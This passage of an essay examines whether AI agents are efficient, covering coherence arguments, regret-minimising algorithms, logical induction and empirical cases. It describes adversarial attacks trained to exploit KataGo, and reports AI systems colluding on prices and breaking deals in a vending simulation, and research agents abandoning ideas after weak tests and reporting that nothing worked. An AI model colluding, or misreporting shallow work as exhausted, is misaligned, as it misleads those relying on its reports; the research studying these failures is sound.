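The definition of instrumental efficiency also assumes that the agent has a single set of preferences, and a market doesn't have one even if each trader does. Suppose Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Alice's utility is peppers × peppers × mushrooms, and Bob's is peppers × mushrooms × mushrooms, so she cares more about peppers and he cares more about mushrooms. They trade until both value one more mushroom at the same number of peppers. A stranger then offers either of them one pepper for one mushroom.

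| | Alice holds | Bob holds | Price of a mushroom | Response to the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is richer | 80 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 20 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 0.80 peppers | Both would accept |
| Bob is richer | 50 peppers, 20 mushrooms | 50 peppers, 80 mushrooms | 1.25 peppers | Both refuse |

When Alice is richer, for example, the trade would raise her utility from 80 × 80 × 50 = 320,000 to 81 × 81 × 49 = 321,489. In both rows the market has 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms in total, and the stranger makes the same offer. A utility function for the market's total holdings would have to rank 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms above 100 of each in the first row and below it in the second, so no such function exists. Yet the stranger can't exploit the market. Alice and Bob accept only trades they prefer, and because they already agree on the price, he can't buy mushrooms from one and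 sell them to the other at a higher price.

A market can still choose a dominated option if we give it preferences about who holds what, instead of about the totals. Suppose Alice and Bob get two more offers. In the first, Alice would give up one pepper and Bob would receive two mushrooms. In the second, Alice would receive three peppers and Bob would give up two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first, and Bob refuses the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and Bob would have exactly what he started with. Refusing both is therefore a dominated choice, even though nobody can extract a profit from the market.

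Cleverer traders would accept both offers and have Alice give Bob one of her extra peppers, leaving each of them a pepper better off. This works if they can agree on how to split the gain and if Bob trusts Alice to pay. Sometimes they don't need a side payment. If a coin toss decides which of them gains a million dollars while the other loses one dollar, both benefit from agreeing beforehand to accept the result. But once the coin has landed, the loser can save a dollar by backing out, so they need an enforceable contract or a partner who keeps promises even at a loss. Whether a group behaves like one efficient agent depends on how well its members can make and keep such bargains, and the same would be true of an AI system made of parts with different goals.

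### From no visible loss to expected utility

The market can take dominated options because it lacks a single utility function. Yudkowsky argues, conversely, that an agent powerful enough to avoid dominated options will look to us as if it maximises expected utility. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* begins with a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, she pays $50 for each taxi ride to a city she prefers. After three rides she is back in Berkeley with $150 less than if she had stayed there.

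A subtler case comes from the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. But most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million, even though this is the first choice preceded by a 90% chance of getting nothing. Suppose a switch decides which of the two smaller chances you get, and it starts on the $1 million. You pay a cent to move it to the $5 million. A roll of a ten-sided die then gives you a one-in-ten chance of staying in the game. If you stay in, you face the original choice, so you pay another cent to move the switch back. Whatever the die shows, you end up with less money than if you had left the switch alone.

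A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern connects such cases to expected utility. An agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- *Completeness.* It can compare any two options, if only by being indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
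- *Independence.* Its preference between two gambles doesn't change when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.
- *Continuity.* No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it in exchange for an improvement.

The traveller violates transitivity and the gambler violates independence. Yudkowsky expects strong optimisation to remove such faults even if nobody sets out to make the agent rational. The agent's programmers may notice that it is wasting money, its training may penalise the waste, or the agent may notice the loss and change its habits.

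The theorem, however, isn't about losses, so the argument needs a separate reason why violating each condition would lead to them. No one has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity. Such an agent might pay a cent to avoid any risk of torture, no matter how small, but nobody can be sure of leaving it worse off.

A more serious gap is that an agent's preferences may be incomplete. A woman with a job offer in Paris at $100,000 and another in Tokyo may be unable to rank them. She isn't indifferent, because another $1,000 for Paris wouldn't make her prefer it. If she swaps Paris for Tokyo, and later swaps Tokyo for the Paris job at $99,000, she has lost $1,000 without ever acting against a preference. But she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. This rule never requires her to act against a preference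 either, since she doesn't prefer the lower-paid Paris job to Tokyo. She then avoids every dominated option, even though no single utility function describes her preferences.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, raised a different objection, that the conclusion rules out no behaviour. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives one point to each action the agent would take in each situation and zero to all others. The agent maximises this function perfectly, even if all it does is twitch. By the same reasoning, the traveller in the taxi maximises utility if she enjoys riding in circles.

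We could exclude such functions by allowing only preferences about the state of the world at a given time, and not about the path that led there. The circular taxi rides would then be a clear mistake. But this restriction also excludes ordinary goals. An author may want somebody to read her book every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world in the last year need not show whether that happened. If we instead allow preferences about whole histories, any record of behaviour fits some utility function.

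The defence is that real agents' utility functions aren't drawn at random. A training process that rewards results doesn't reward riding in circles, so it is unlikely to produce an agent that wants to do that. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, therefore argues for a tendency rather than a logical guarantee. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of a creature that values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue ones. If the creature becomes more consistent, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin.

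According to the same page, an agent will reform itself in this way only if it can detect the inconsistency, faces a realistic loss large enough to bother about, wants to avoid that loss by becoming coherent, and can change its own preferences. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure towards coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter.

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) rejects the argument that advanced AI must act as an expected-utility maximiser to avoid exploitation. One problem is that this protection against exploitation may not be worth the resources it takes. Company boards often vote by majority, and three directors with consistent views can still produce majorities for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Outsiders rarely exploit these cycles because they seldom know the directors' preferences well enough or control the right options, and deceiving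 the board is usually easier. An AI system might similarly benefit more from spending its computing power on understanding the world than on making its preferences consistent.

Yudkowsky makes a narrower claim than the one these objections defeat. He accepts that perfect coherence would take too much computation for any real agent. For example, an advanced AI might give a low probability to a mathematical statement and then, after thinking of a helpful lemma, give a higher probability to the statement and the lemma together. He claims that humans won't be able to predict any specific large violation in advance, because the agent could easily remove any violation that we could easily foresee. He leaves room for harmless inconsistencies that aren't worth fixing, and he warns against making a safety method depend on the agent's coherence.

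*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but replies that if you find it useful to model a system as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. The objection from completeness also does less damage to this version of the claim, which is about the observer. Even if an agent can't rank every pair of options, we can still ask whether any human can name an option that the agent would prefer to the one it chose.

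### Mistakes and unknown goals

Fama's joint-hypothesis problem has a counterpart for agents. We can test an agent's efficiency only together with an assumption about its goals, because an apparent mistake may show that it wants something else.

The owners of an AI system that plans routes for delivery vans might believe it is minimising travel time, then see it send a van down a 40-minute road when the motorway would take 30 minutes. The system may have misjudged the traffic, or it may be avoiding the motorway's $6 toll. The owners can learn more by waiving the toll. If the system switches to the motorway, it was probably trading time against money. If it keeps to the slow road, the toll wasn't the reason, and a mistake becomes more likely.

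A defender of the system could then suggest that it values the scenery. Shah's construction guarantees that some goal will fit any record of choices, so a defender who can pick the goal afterwards can never be proved wrong. The claim of efficiency is testable only if we fix the goal in advance or test each proposed goal against choices we haven't yet seen. Fixing the goal is easy in chess, because the rules define winning. It is harder with a trained AI system. Its designers know what they rewarded, but the system may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same rewards during training.

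Fama trusted event studies most because the choice of model hardly matters over a day or two. The equivalent for agents is a choice that would be bad for almost any goal. Paying $150 to end up where you started is a waste whether you want paperclips, cures for diseases or chess victories. If people can repeatedly predict that an agent will waste money this way, the agent is very probably inefficient, almost whatever its goals are.

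A loss is much harder to interpret when it could be an investment. A pool hustler misses easy shots while the stake is $5, and a spectator who knows the game can see what he should have done to win it. But a spectator who concludes that the hustler can't play, and challenges him for $500, hasn't realized that he was losing on purpose to attract a larger bet.

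## Can an agent be proved efficient relative to a class of rivals?

A single agent has no competitors to correct its errors, but it can simulate critics and learn from experience which of them to follow. Computer scientists have proved that some such procedures do about as well as every rival in a stated class. Most of the proofs concern average performance over very many decisions, and they apply to humans only if the class contains whatever humans would have proposed.

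### Keeping up with a thousand strategies

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 similar decisions with advice from 1,000 strategies. After each decision, it finds out how much every strategy would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the strategy with the lowest total loss.

Hedge, an algorithm by Freund and Schapire, keeps this regret low. It gives all strategies the same weight at first. After every round it multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the number η sets how fast it learns. It then picks a strategy at random to follow, with chances proportional to the weights. For N strategies and T rounds, *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) sets η to √(8 ln N / T) and gives the guarantee

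expected regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

In the example, η is about 0.074, so a strategy that loses a full point loses 7% of its weight. A strategy that has lost 100 points more than another has about 1/1,700 of the other's weight. The agent can expect to trail the best strategy by at most √(5,000 × 6.91), or about 186 points, which is 0.019 a round.

To see why, let every weight start at 1 and follow the total. If the best strategy loses L points altogether, its own weight ends at e^(−ηL), so the total can't end below that. But in a round where the agent expects to lose ℓ, the total shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. The agent therefore can't lose much more than the best strategy does. Putting the two facts together gives

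expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term accounts for points lost by learning slowly, and the second for points lost by overreacting to chance. The η used in Hedge makes the two terms equal, at about 93 points each.

The guarantee holds even against the luckiest of the thousand strategies. If a coin toss decided every loss, no agent could expect to lose fewer than 5,000 points, yet the luckiest strategy would probably lose about 160 fewer. Most of the 186 points can therefore be luck that can be identified only in hindsight. This is why no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the best analysis of Hedge matches the theoretical limit. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) points out that the bound is often too pessimistic in easier cases.

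But the gap can also be a real gain that the agent misses. A strategy with a genuine advantage of 0.01 a round gains 100 points over the run, which is well within the margin. Someone who knew beforehand which strategy it was could beat the agent, so the agent would be inefficient relative to her. With a million rounds the margin shrinks to 0.002 a round, but it never reaches zero.

More seriously, regret leaves out how another strategy would have changed the world. Suppose a shopkeeper has one competitor, who copies her price from the day before. She loses 0.6 a day if both charge a low price, 0.3 if both charge a high one, and 0.9 if only she charges a high one. If she always charges the low price, so does he. She has no regret, because she would have lost more by charging a high price against the low prices he actually set. Yet if she had charged the high price throughout, he would have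 followed her, and she would have lost half as much.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) therefore defines policy regret, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost by following the other strategy from the start. The paper shows that an agent that sees only its own losses can't guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, since the opponent might respond to a single early move by imposing high losses from then on. If the opponent's memory is short, the agent can repeat each choice for longer than the opponent remembers and so learn what loss that choice leads to. An agent whose decisions permanently change the world can't rely on this method.

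### An agent that no efficient trader can exploit

Hedge deals with choices, and the best-known result of this kind for beliefs is in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). *Logical Induction* studies uncertainty about facts that an agent could work out with enough time, such as a distant digit of π. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it requires an agent to be at least as sure of every logical consequence of a belief as of the belief itself.

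"Logical Induction" treats the agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the agent must buy and sell at the prices it names while a separate program slowly lists theorems. The rivals are all the traders that run in polynomial time, meaning that each one's computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the agent if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount but its possible gains have no limit. An agent is a logical inductor if none of these traders can exploit it.

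For example, suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked only $10 and gains another 50 cents every day from then on. A trader can also profit without knowing any mathematics, by buying both a statement and its negation when together they cost less than $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues build a logical inductor by having the agent simulate more traders each day. The agent gives each trader a budget and combines their orders, with less weight on traders further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the combination can gain only a tiny amount. Because the combination never makes an unlimited profit, none of the traders in it can either. The agent thus contains its own market, which partly makes up for its lack of outside competitors.

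Such prices always exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with them. This continuity rule handles the earlier problem of the man who raises his hand whenever an agent puts the chance of his doing so below one half. In the market, the corresponding statement is "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. The rule excludes that trader, so part of the solution is to narrow the class of rivals.

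A logical inductor eventually learns any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor learns to predict one of those outputs long before it could run the program on each new input. If nobody can efficiently predict the remote digits of π, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of 10%. If the inductor receives the results of its earlier estimates before it makes the next ones, no efficient method can find a lasting bias in its estimates. This comes close to epistemic efficiency relative to the traders.

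The guarantee has no deadline, however. A trader that makes a billion dollars and then stops hasn't exploited the inductor, because its profit was finite. An inductor could therefore set absurd prices for its first million days and still meet the guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long the inductor will take to become confident of it. Such a program would let us find out whether any statement has a proof by checking its price on the right day, and logicians proved long ago that no program can determine this for all statements. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a given task will need.

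### Forecasts without errors that a group can reveal

Multicalibration gives up some of this generality in return for definite limits on the resources it needs. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to stop algorithms from discriminating against groups of people. Suppose a bank gives each of 1,000 applicants from one district a 30% chance of repaying a loan, and 300 of them would repay. The forecasts are right on average. But half the applicants have steady jobs and repay 50% of the time, while the other half repay only 10% of the time. Anyone who checks the applicants' jobs can then tell that the forecasts are too low for the first group and too high for the second.

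Let x be a forecast, p the true probability given the forecaster's information, and C a collection of groups. Forecasts are multicalibrated if

|E(x − p | S, x = v)| ≤ α

for every group S in C and every forecast value v that is common enough to measure, where α is a small tolerance. This is the condition for epistemic efficiency with a margin of error and with C in place of everything the observer knows.

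The algorithm starts with any set of forecasts and looks for a group in which forecasts of the same value are wrong on average. It corrects those forecasts and looks again. Each correction reduces the average squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process has to end. The final forecasts are also almost as accurate as those of the best forecaster in any reference class we choose beforehand.

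Covering more groups takes little extra data but much more time. With 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are about 63 million ways to define a group by four of them. Covering all of these groups takes roughly 2.6 times as many examples as covering 1,000 groups, but about 63,000 times as long. Some collections of groups allow shortcuts, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that a general shortcut would also solve a learning problem that computer scientists consider very hard.

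The method covers only groups above a minimum size, and p depends only on what the forecaster can know. The forecasts can therefore be multicalibrated even if an applicant who has secretly decided to leave the country can predict that the bank's forecast for him is too high.

### An auction among plans

The closest formal counterpart of instrumental efficiency comes from Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Its rivals are hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option for each decision and promise a certain reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get, and it has to meet two requirements:

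1. In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than its actual rewards.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends, and its total shortfall in those tests must grow without limit.

An agent may therefore keep rejecting a supposedly better plan only if the plan's source has a bad record.

Oesterheld and colleagues meet these requirements with an auction. The agent keeps an account for each hypothesis. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. It then subtracts the bid from the winner's account and adds the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. In round n, this can be 1/n for the first hypothesis on the list, a quarter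 of that for the second, a ninth of it for the third, and so on.

Suppose the first hypothesis promises a reward of 0.9 but delivers 0.5, and the second promises 0.6 and delivers it. After a failed test, the first has a balance of 0.5, so it must save another 0.1 from its allowance before it can outbid the second. This takes about 105 rounds around round 1,000 and about 105,000 rounds around round 1,000,000. The agent never stops testing the first hypothesis, but it does so less and less often, so its average reward approaches 0.6.

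More generally, if an efficient program can identify an option that always pays at least a certain amount, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run. It will also be at least as high as the average payoff of an option whose results look random to every efficient program. If one option pays 0.6 for certain and another pays 1 or 0 depending on a remote binary digit of π, this agent learns to take the 0.6, whereas the only recommendation in ordinary decision theory is to calculate the digit.

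The theory also handles a case that the earlier definition of instrumental efficiency can't. Suppose one box always contains 0.5, while a second contains 1 if the agent's program picks the first box and nothing if it picks the second. When the agent takes the 0.5, a spectator can correctly say that the second box contains twice as much. By the earlier definition, the agent has made a mistake, even though it could never have collected the larger amount. Oesterheld and colleagues judge a recommendation only by what the agent gets from following it. A hypothesis that recommends the second box fails every test, so the agent settles on the first.

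This also distinguishes their theory from regret minimisation. In one of their examples, an agent takes the first of two options with probability p. The first option gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and the second gives p/4 more than the first. An agent that always takes the first gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. An agent that always takes the second has no regret but gets 0.25, the lowest possible reward.

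The guarantees again hold only in the long run, and they assume that the agent survives its tests. They also cover only the reward for the current decision, so an agent built this way would learn to win the pool hustler's $5 games rather than lose them to attract a larger bet.

The agent must also use more computing power than its rivals. A hypothesis that could simulate the agent could always recommend an option the agent was about to reject and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, which would break the second requirement. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the extra computing power can grow as slowly as we like, but it can't be zero. So if the class includes every program people could run on their computers, the agent needs more computing power than those programs.

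Even an agent that meets both requirements can miss an obvious gain. Suppose two such agents repeatedly play a game in which each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both betray each other, while a player who betrays a cooperator gains at the other's expense. They may learn to cooperate, but they may also settle on a pattern that gives them 0.31 each, because the theory allows almost any outcome in which each gets more than it could guarantee on its own.

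### Traders with limited memory and time

*A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) applies similar ideas to real markets, connecting efficiency with computation. Whether a market is efficient can depend on a trader's resources, such as memory. Suppose a share rises for two days, falls for two days, and keeps repeating this pattern. A trader who remembers only yesterday's move can't profit, because a rise is followed equally often by another rise and by a fall. A trader who remembers the last two days can predict every move, so the market is efficient relative to the first trader but not the second.

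Maymin's *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010) connects market efficiency to the open problem of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly even when they are large, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. A trader with 60 signals, each of which he can use or ignore, has about 10¹⁸ possible combinations. He can quickly check whether one of them would have made money in the past, but he can't try them all. If no shortcut exists, a profitable combination may go unnoticed and prices won't reflect it.

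This is a problem for the idea that prices reflect everything, but not for relative efficiency, because nobody can profit from a pattern that nobody can find. The result concerns how difficulty grows in the hardest cases, so it doesn't show how hard any particular market is to beat. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) adds that AI is pushing markets towards both efficiency and collusion between firms. This claim is much looser, because better AI can find more patterns but can't change whether P equals NP.

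### Are humans in the class?

These results support the central step of the informal argument. An agent can remove the errors a whole class of critics would exploit, without outside competitors and without being right about everything. But the proofs assume the agent gets feedback on a long series of decisions. They don't show that it will choose well the first time it faces a new kind of problem, which is when a human might most want to know whether its plan has a flaw.

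These results also don't show that humans belong to the class of rivals. If a person can write down her method as a rule, a large enough class of programs will contain it. But doctors may notice things about a patient that they can't put into words and that aren't in the records.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) gives a test for such knowledge. Suppose an algorithm finds no relevant difference between 200 patients and assigns each a 20% risk of a heart attack. If the patients the doctor worries about have clearly more heart attacks than the rest, her judgement contains information that no predictor in the class can fully account for. The algorithm is then inefficient relative to her. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes how to remove this advantage by having the algorithm learn, within each such group of patients, how outcomes depend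 on the doctor's forecasts. This requires the doctor to share her forecasts with the algorithm.

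## Do today's AI systems leave better options that humans can see?

Today's AI systems do miss better options that humans can see, even in games where no human can beat them on equal terms. How much each case counts against a system's efficiency depends on whether its goal is clear, whether someone could name the better option in advance, and whether that person had a computer's help.

### Fortresses and human partners in chess

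In chess, where the goal is clear, an engine looks ahead through millions of positions and estimates how good each one is. These estimates have long been unreliable for fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can't break. Suppose a chain of locked pawns runs across the whole board, and White has an extra rook but no gap through which it can enter Black's half. Black can move his king back and forth, and the game is a draw. A good human player sees this quickly by checking where the rook could get in. An engine may find that White is a rook ahead at the end of every line it examines and rate the position as an easy win for White. Either player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that may be further than the engine looks.

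An unaided human can predict the direction of this error, so the engine is epistemically inefficient relative to that human in such positions. Its moves may still be fine, since moving the rook around does no harm if the game is a draw whatever White does. The error does harm earlier, when an engine with a winning position makes an exchange of pieces that lets Black build the fortress. A human who warned against the exchange would have named a better move beforehand. Newer engines evaluate positions with neural networks and make this error less often, but chess problem composers can still construct positions that these engines misjudge.

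Humans once improved on engines in ordinary games too. The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov later recounted that in 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at choosing which positions the machines should examine.

Much of that advantage seems to have gone. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the main international federation lets them use engines. Nearly every game at the top level now ends in a draw. If human guidance regularly found winning chances that engines overlook, the best players should win more often. The draws don't prove that humans add nothing, because both sides have a human partner. Good play by both sides may also always lead to a draw, in which case nobody could improve on an engine that already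 draws. A cleaner test would compare the same engine with and without a human partner, at equal thinking time.

### A blind spot in Go

Go provides stronger evidence. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, is far better than any human, and its goal is as clear as a chess engine's.

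In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of it. The adversary started from random play and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that its opponent would choose moves the way it did. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

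The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules its designers had given it. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, but only against a KataGo that didn't look ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and repeated the training. This produced a much more serious attack, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo.

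In this second attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough to outplay the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million, about 2,400 times as many, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. A search that large takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

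Yet the adversary is a poor player that human amateurs can beat. It wins by exploiting one fault in KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned to exploit the same fault by studying the adversary's games. Playing without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

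Pelrine could predict before a game what KataGo would do wrong, and he was right too often for it to be luck. However, he had learned the trick from a machine. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it to analyse their games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo wasn't efficient relative to humans who could train their own program, though in 2021 it might have seemed efficient relative to every human.

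### Attempts to repair KataGo

The fault looks easy to repair, since anyone who knows the trick can teach a novice to avoid it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- *Practice positions.* From December 2022, KataGo's training began a small share of games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way.
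- *Repeated attack and defence.* The researchers trained KataGo against the adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds.
- *A different network.* KataGo's network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly.

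The first two defences worked against the attacks that KataGo had trained on, but every defence failed when the researchers trained new attackers against it. The table includes the original attack for comparison.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
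| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table use rings that differ in size and shape, but these differences hardly matter to a human defender. KataGo had evidently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Another attacker found a different fault. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from capturing one back. This attacker needed only 6% of KataGo's training effort and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, although it did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

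The repairs did make attacks harder, especially for humans. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* records a game that Pelrine won in March 2024 against a version with practice positions, but that version examined only one position per move. More search requires more precise play from the attacker, which is hard for a person to learn. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that mixes transformer layers with conventional ones and greatly reduced the original ring attacker's success rate from about 70%. An attacker trained against the new network is a harder test, since practice positions had also stopped the original attacker.

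### The 2026 handicap match

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one without relying on a trick. He had a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones.

Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, but he had a head start, and KataGo took back roughly 13 points of it in the second game and 7 in the third. On balance, KataGo played better than he did even in the games it lost. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin said before the match that humans simply can't beat AI in an even game.

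Shin did point to one possible weakness, that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. A program that learns by playing against itself evaluates a gamble as if the opponent will answer it correctly, so gambles rarely score well. Against a tired human, a risky move that forces a difficult decision might offer better chances than a sound one. If so, Shin had described a better strategy that KataGo predictably doesn't use. But he described it after the match, and nobody has shown that KataGo would win more handicap games by gambling.

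The first game shows how hard it is to identify individual mistakes. Human players seldom choose the second move KataGo played, and Shin thought it might have given up about a point. But it also made his month of preparation useless, and he lost the game. The move could therefore have been a mistake by the standard of perfect play and still have been a good way to beat Shin. KataGo's calculations don't account for an opponent's preparation, so it was probably luck that the move surprised him.

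### A shop that turned down easy money

A shop's goal is harder to define than a game's. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which described it as the owner of a vending machine and told it to generate profits. It lost money instead. The Decoder reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

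Anthropic also reported that a customer offered the shopkeeper $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that sells for about $15 online. Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Anyone in the office could see that accepting would have made a profit of up to $85.

The cubes sold at a loss are weaker evidence than the refused Irn-Bru sale. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, so Claude may have put pleasing customers ahead of the profits it was told to seek. By that standard, selling a cube at a loss was not a mistake. But the Irn-Bru sale would have pleased the customer and made money, so refusing it was a mistake by either standard.

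Claude also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up almost all its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claude announced that it would stop, but within days it was giving discounts again. The employee had identified the better policy before Claude resumed the discounts, and Claude had agreed with it, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the mistake.

The second phase went much better. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, added software to track customers, and opened shops in New York and London. The business became profitable, though it was still vulnerable to manipulation and legal mistakes. Anthropic judged that the gap between a capable system and a completely robust one "remains wide". Because the tools changed along with the models, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

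Simulations allow fairer comparisons between models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, designed by Andon Labs, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and deals with suppliers who may try to cheat it. The model's score is the average of five runs. In a newer version, several models compete. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

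This score shows that Opus 5 did better than two rivals, but all three could have overlooked something obvious. The models discussed prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Undercutting can be the best choice for a single seller, even if everyone might have earned more by keeping to the agreement, and in real life the agreement would probably have been illegal. To test efficiency, someone would have to write down a better strategy beforehand and run it against the same competitors.

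### Research agents that know their work is weak

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to a test of this kind, because they recorded predictions before the experiment. They gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. The questions were how to control a language model's personality and how to detect when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with $3,000 to spend on the model and extra money for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results.

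The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had thought of promising ideas, many close to the researchers' own, but gave them up after small, weak tests and reported that nothing had worked. The agent studying personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The money had no other use, so further experiments could only have helped.

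Before the runs, twelve of the coauthors predicted what would happen:

| Prediction | How many expected it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Correct |
| The agent gets stuck in technical errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 | Wrong |
| The paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Correct |

The experts could therefore predict how the agents would waste their opportunities, but they underestimated the agents' engineering ability. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost every technical fault without help. If the experts had explained the result only afterwards, their mistake about engineering would probably have gone unnoticed.

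Kirgis and colleagues had also seen the shortcuts in trial runs and told the agents to spend a minimum time exploring. Neither this nor criticism from a copy of the model solved the problem. The copy reviewed the drafts repeatedly and never recommended acceptance. It made many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but mixed them with trivial ones. The agents responded by adding qualifications to their claims instead of changing the experiments. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, and the conference would have rejected them unread for that alone.

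Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But these biases can't explain the page limit or the unspent money. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all the same failures. The results are weaker evidence about Opus 5 and other newer models, which the researchers plan to test.

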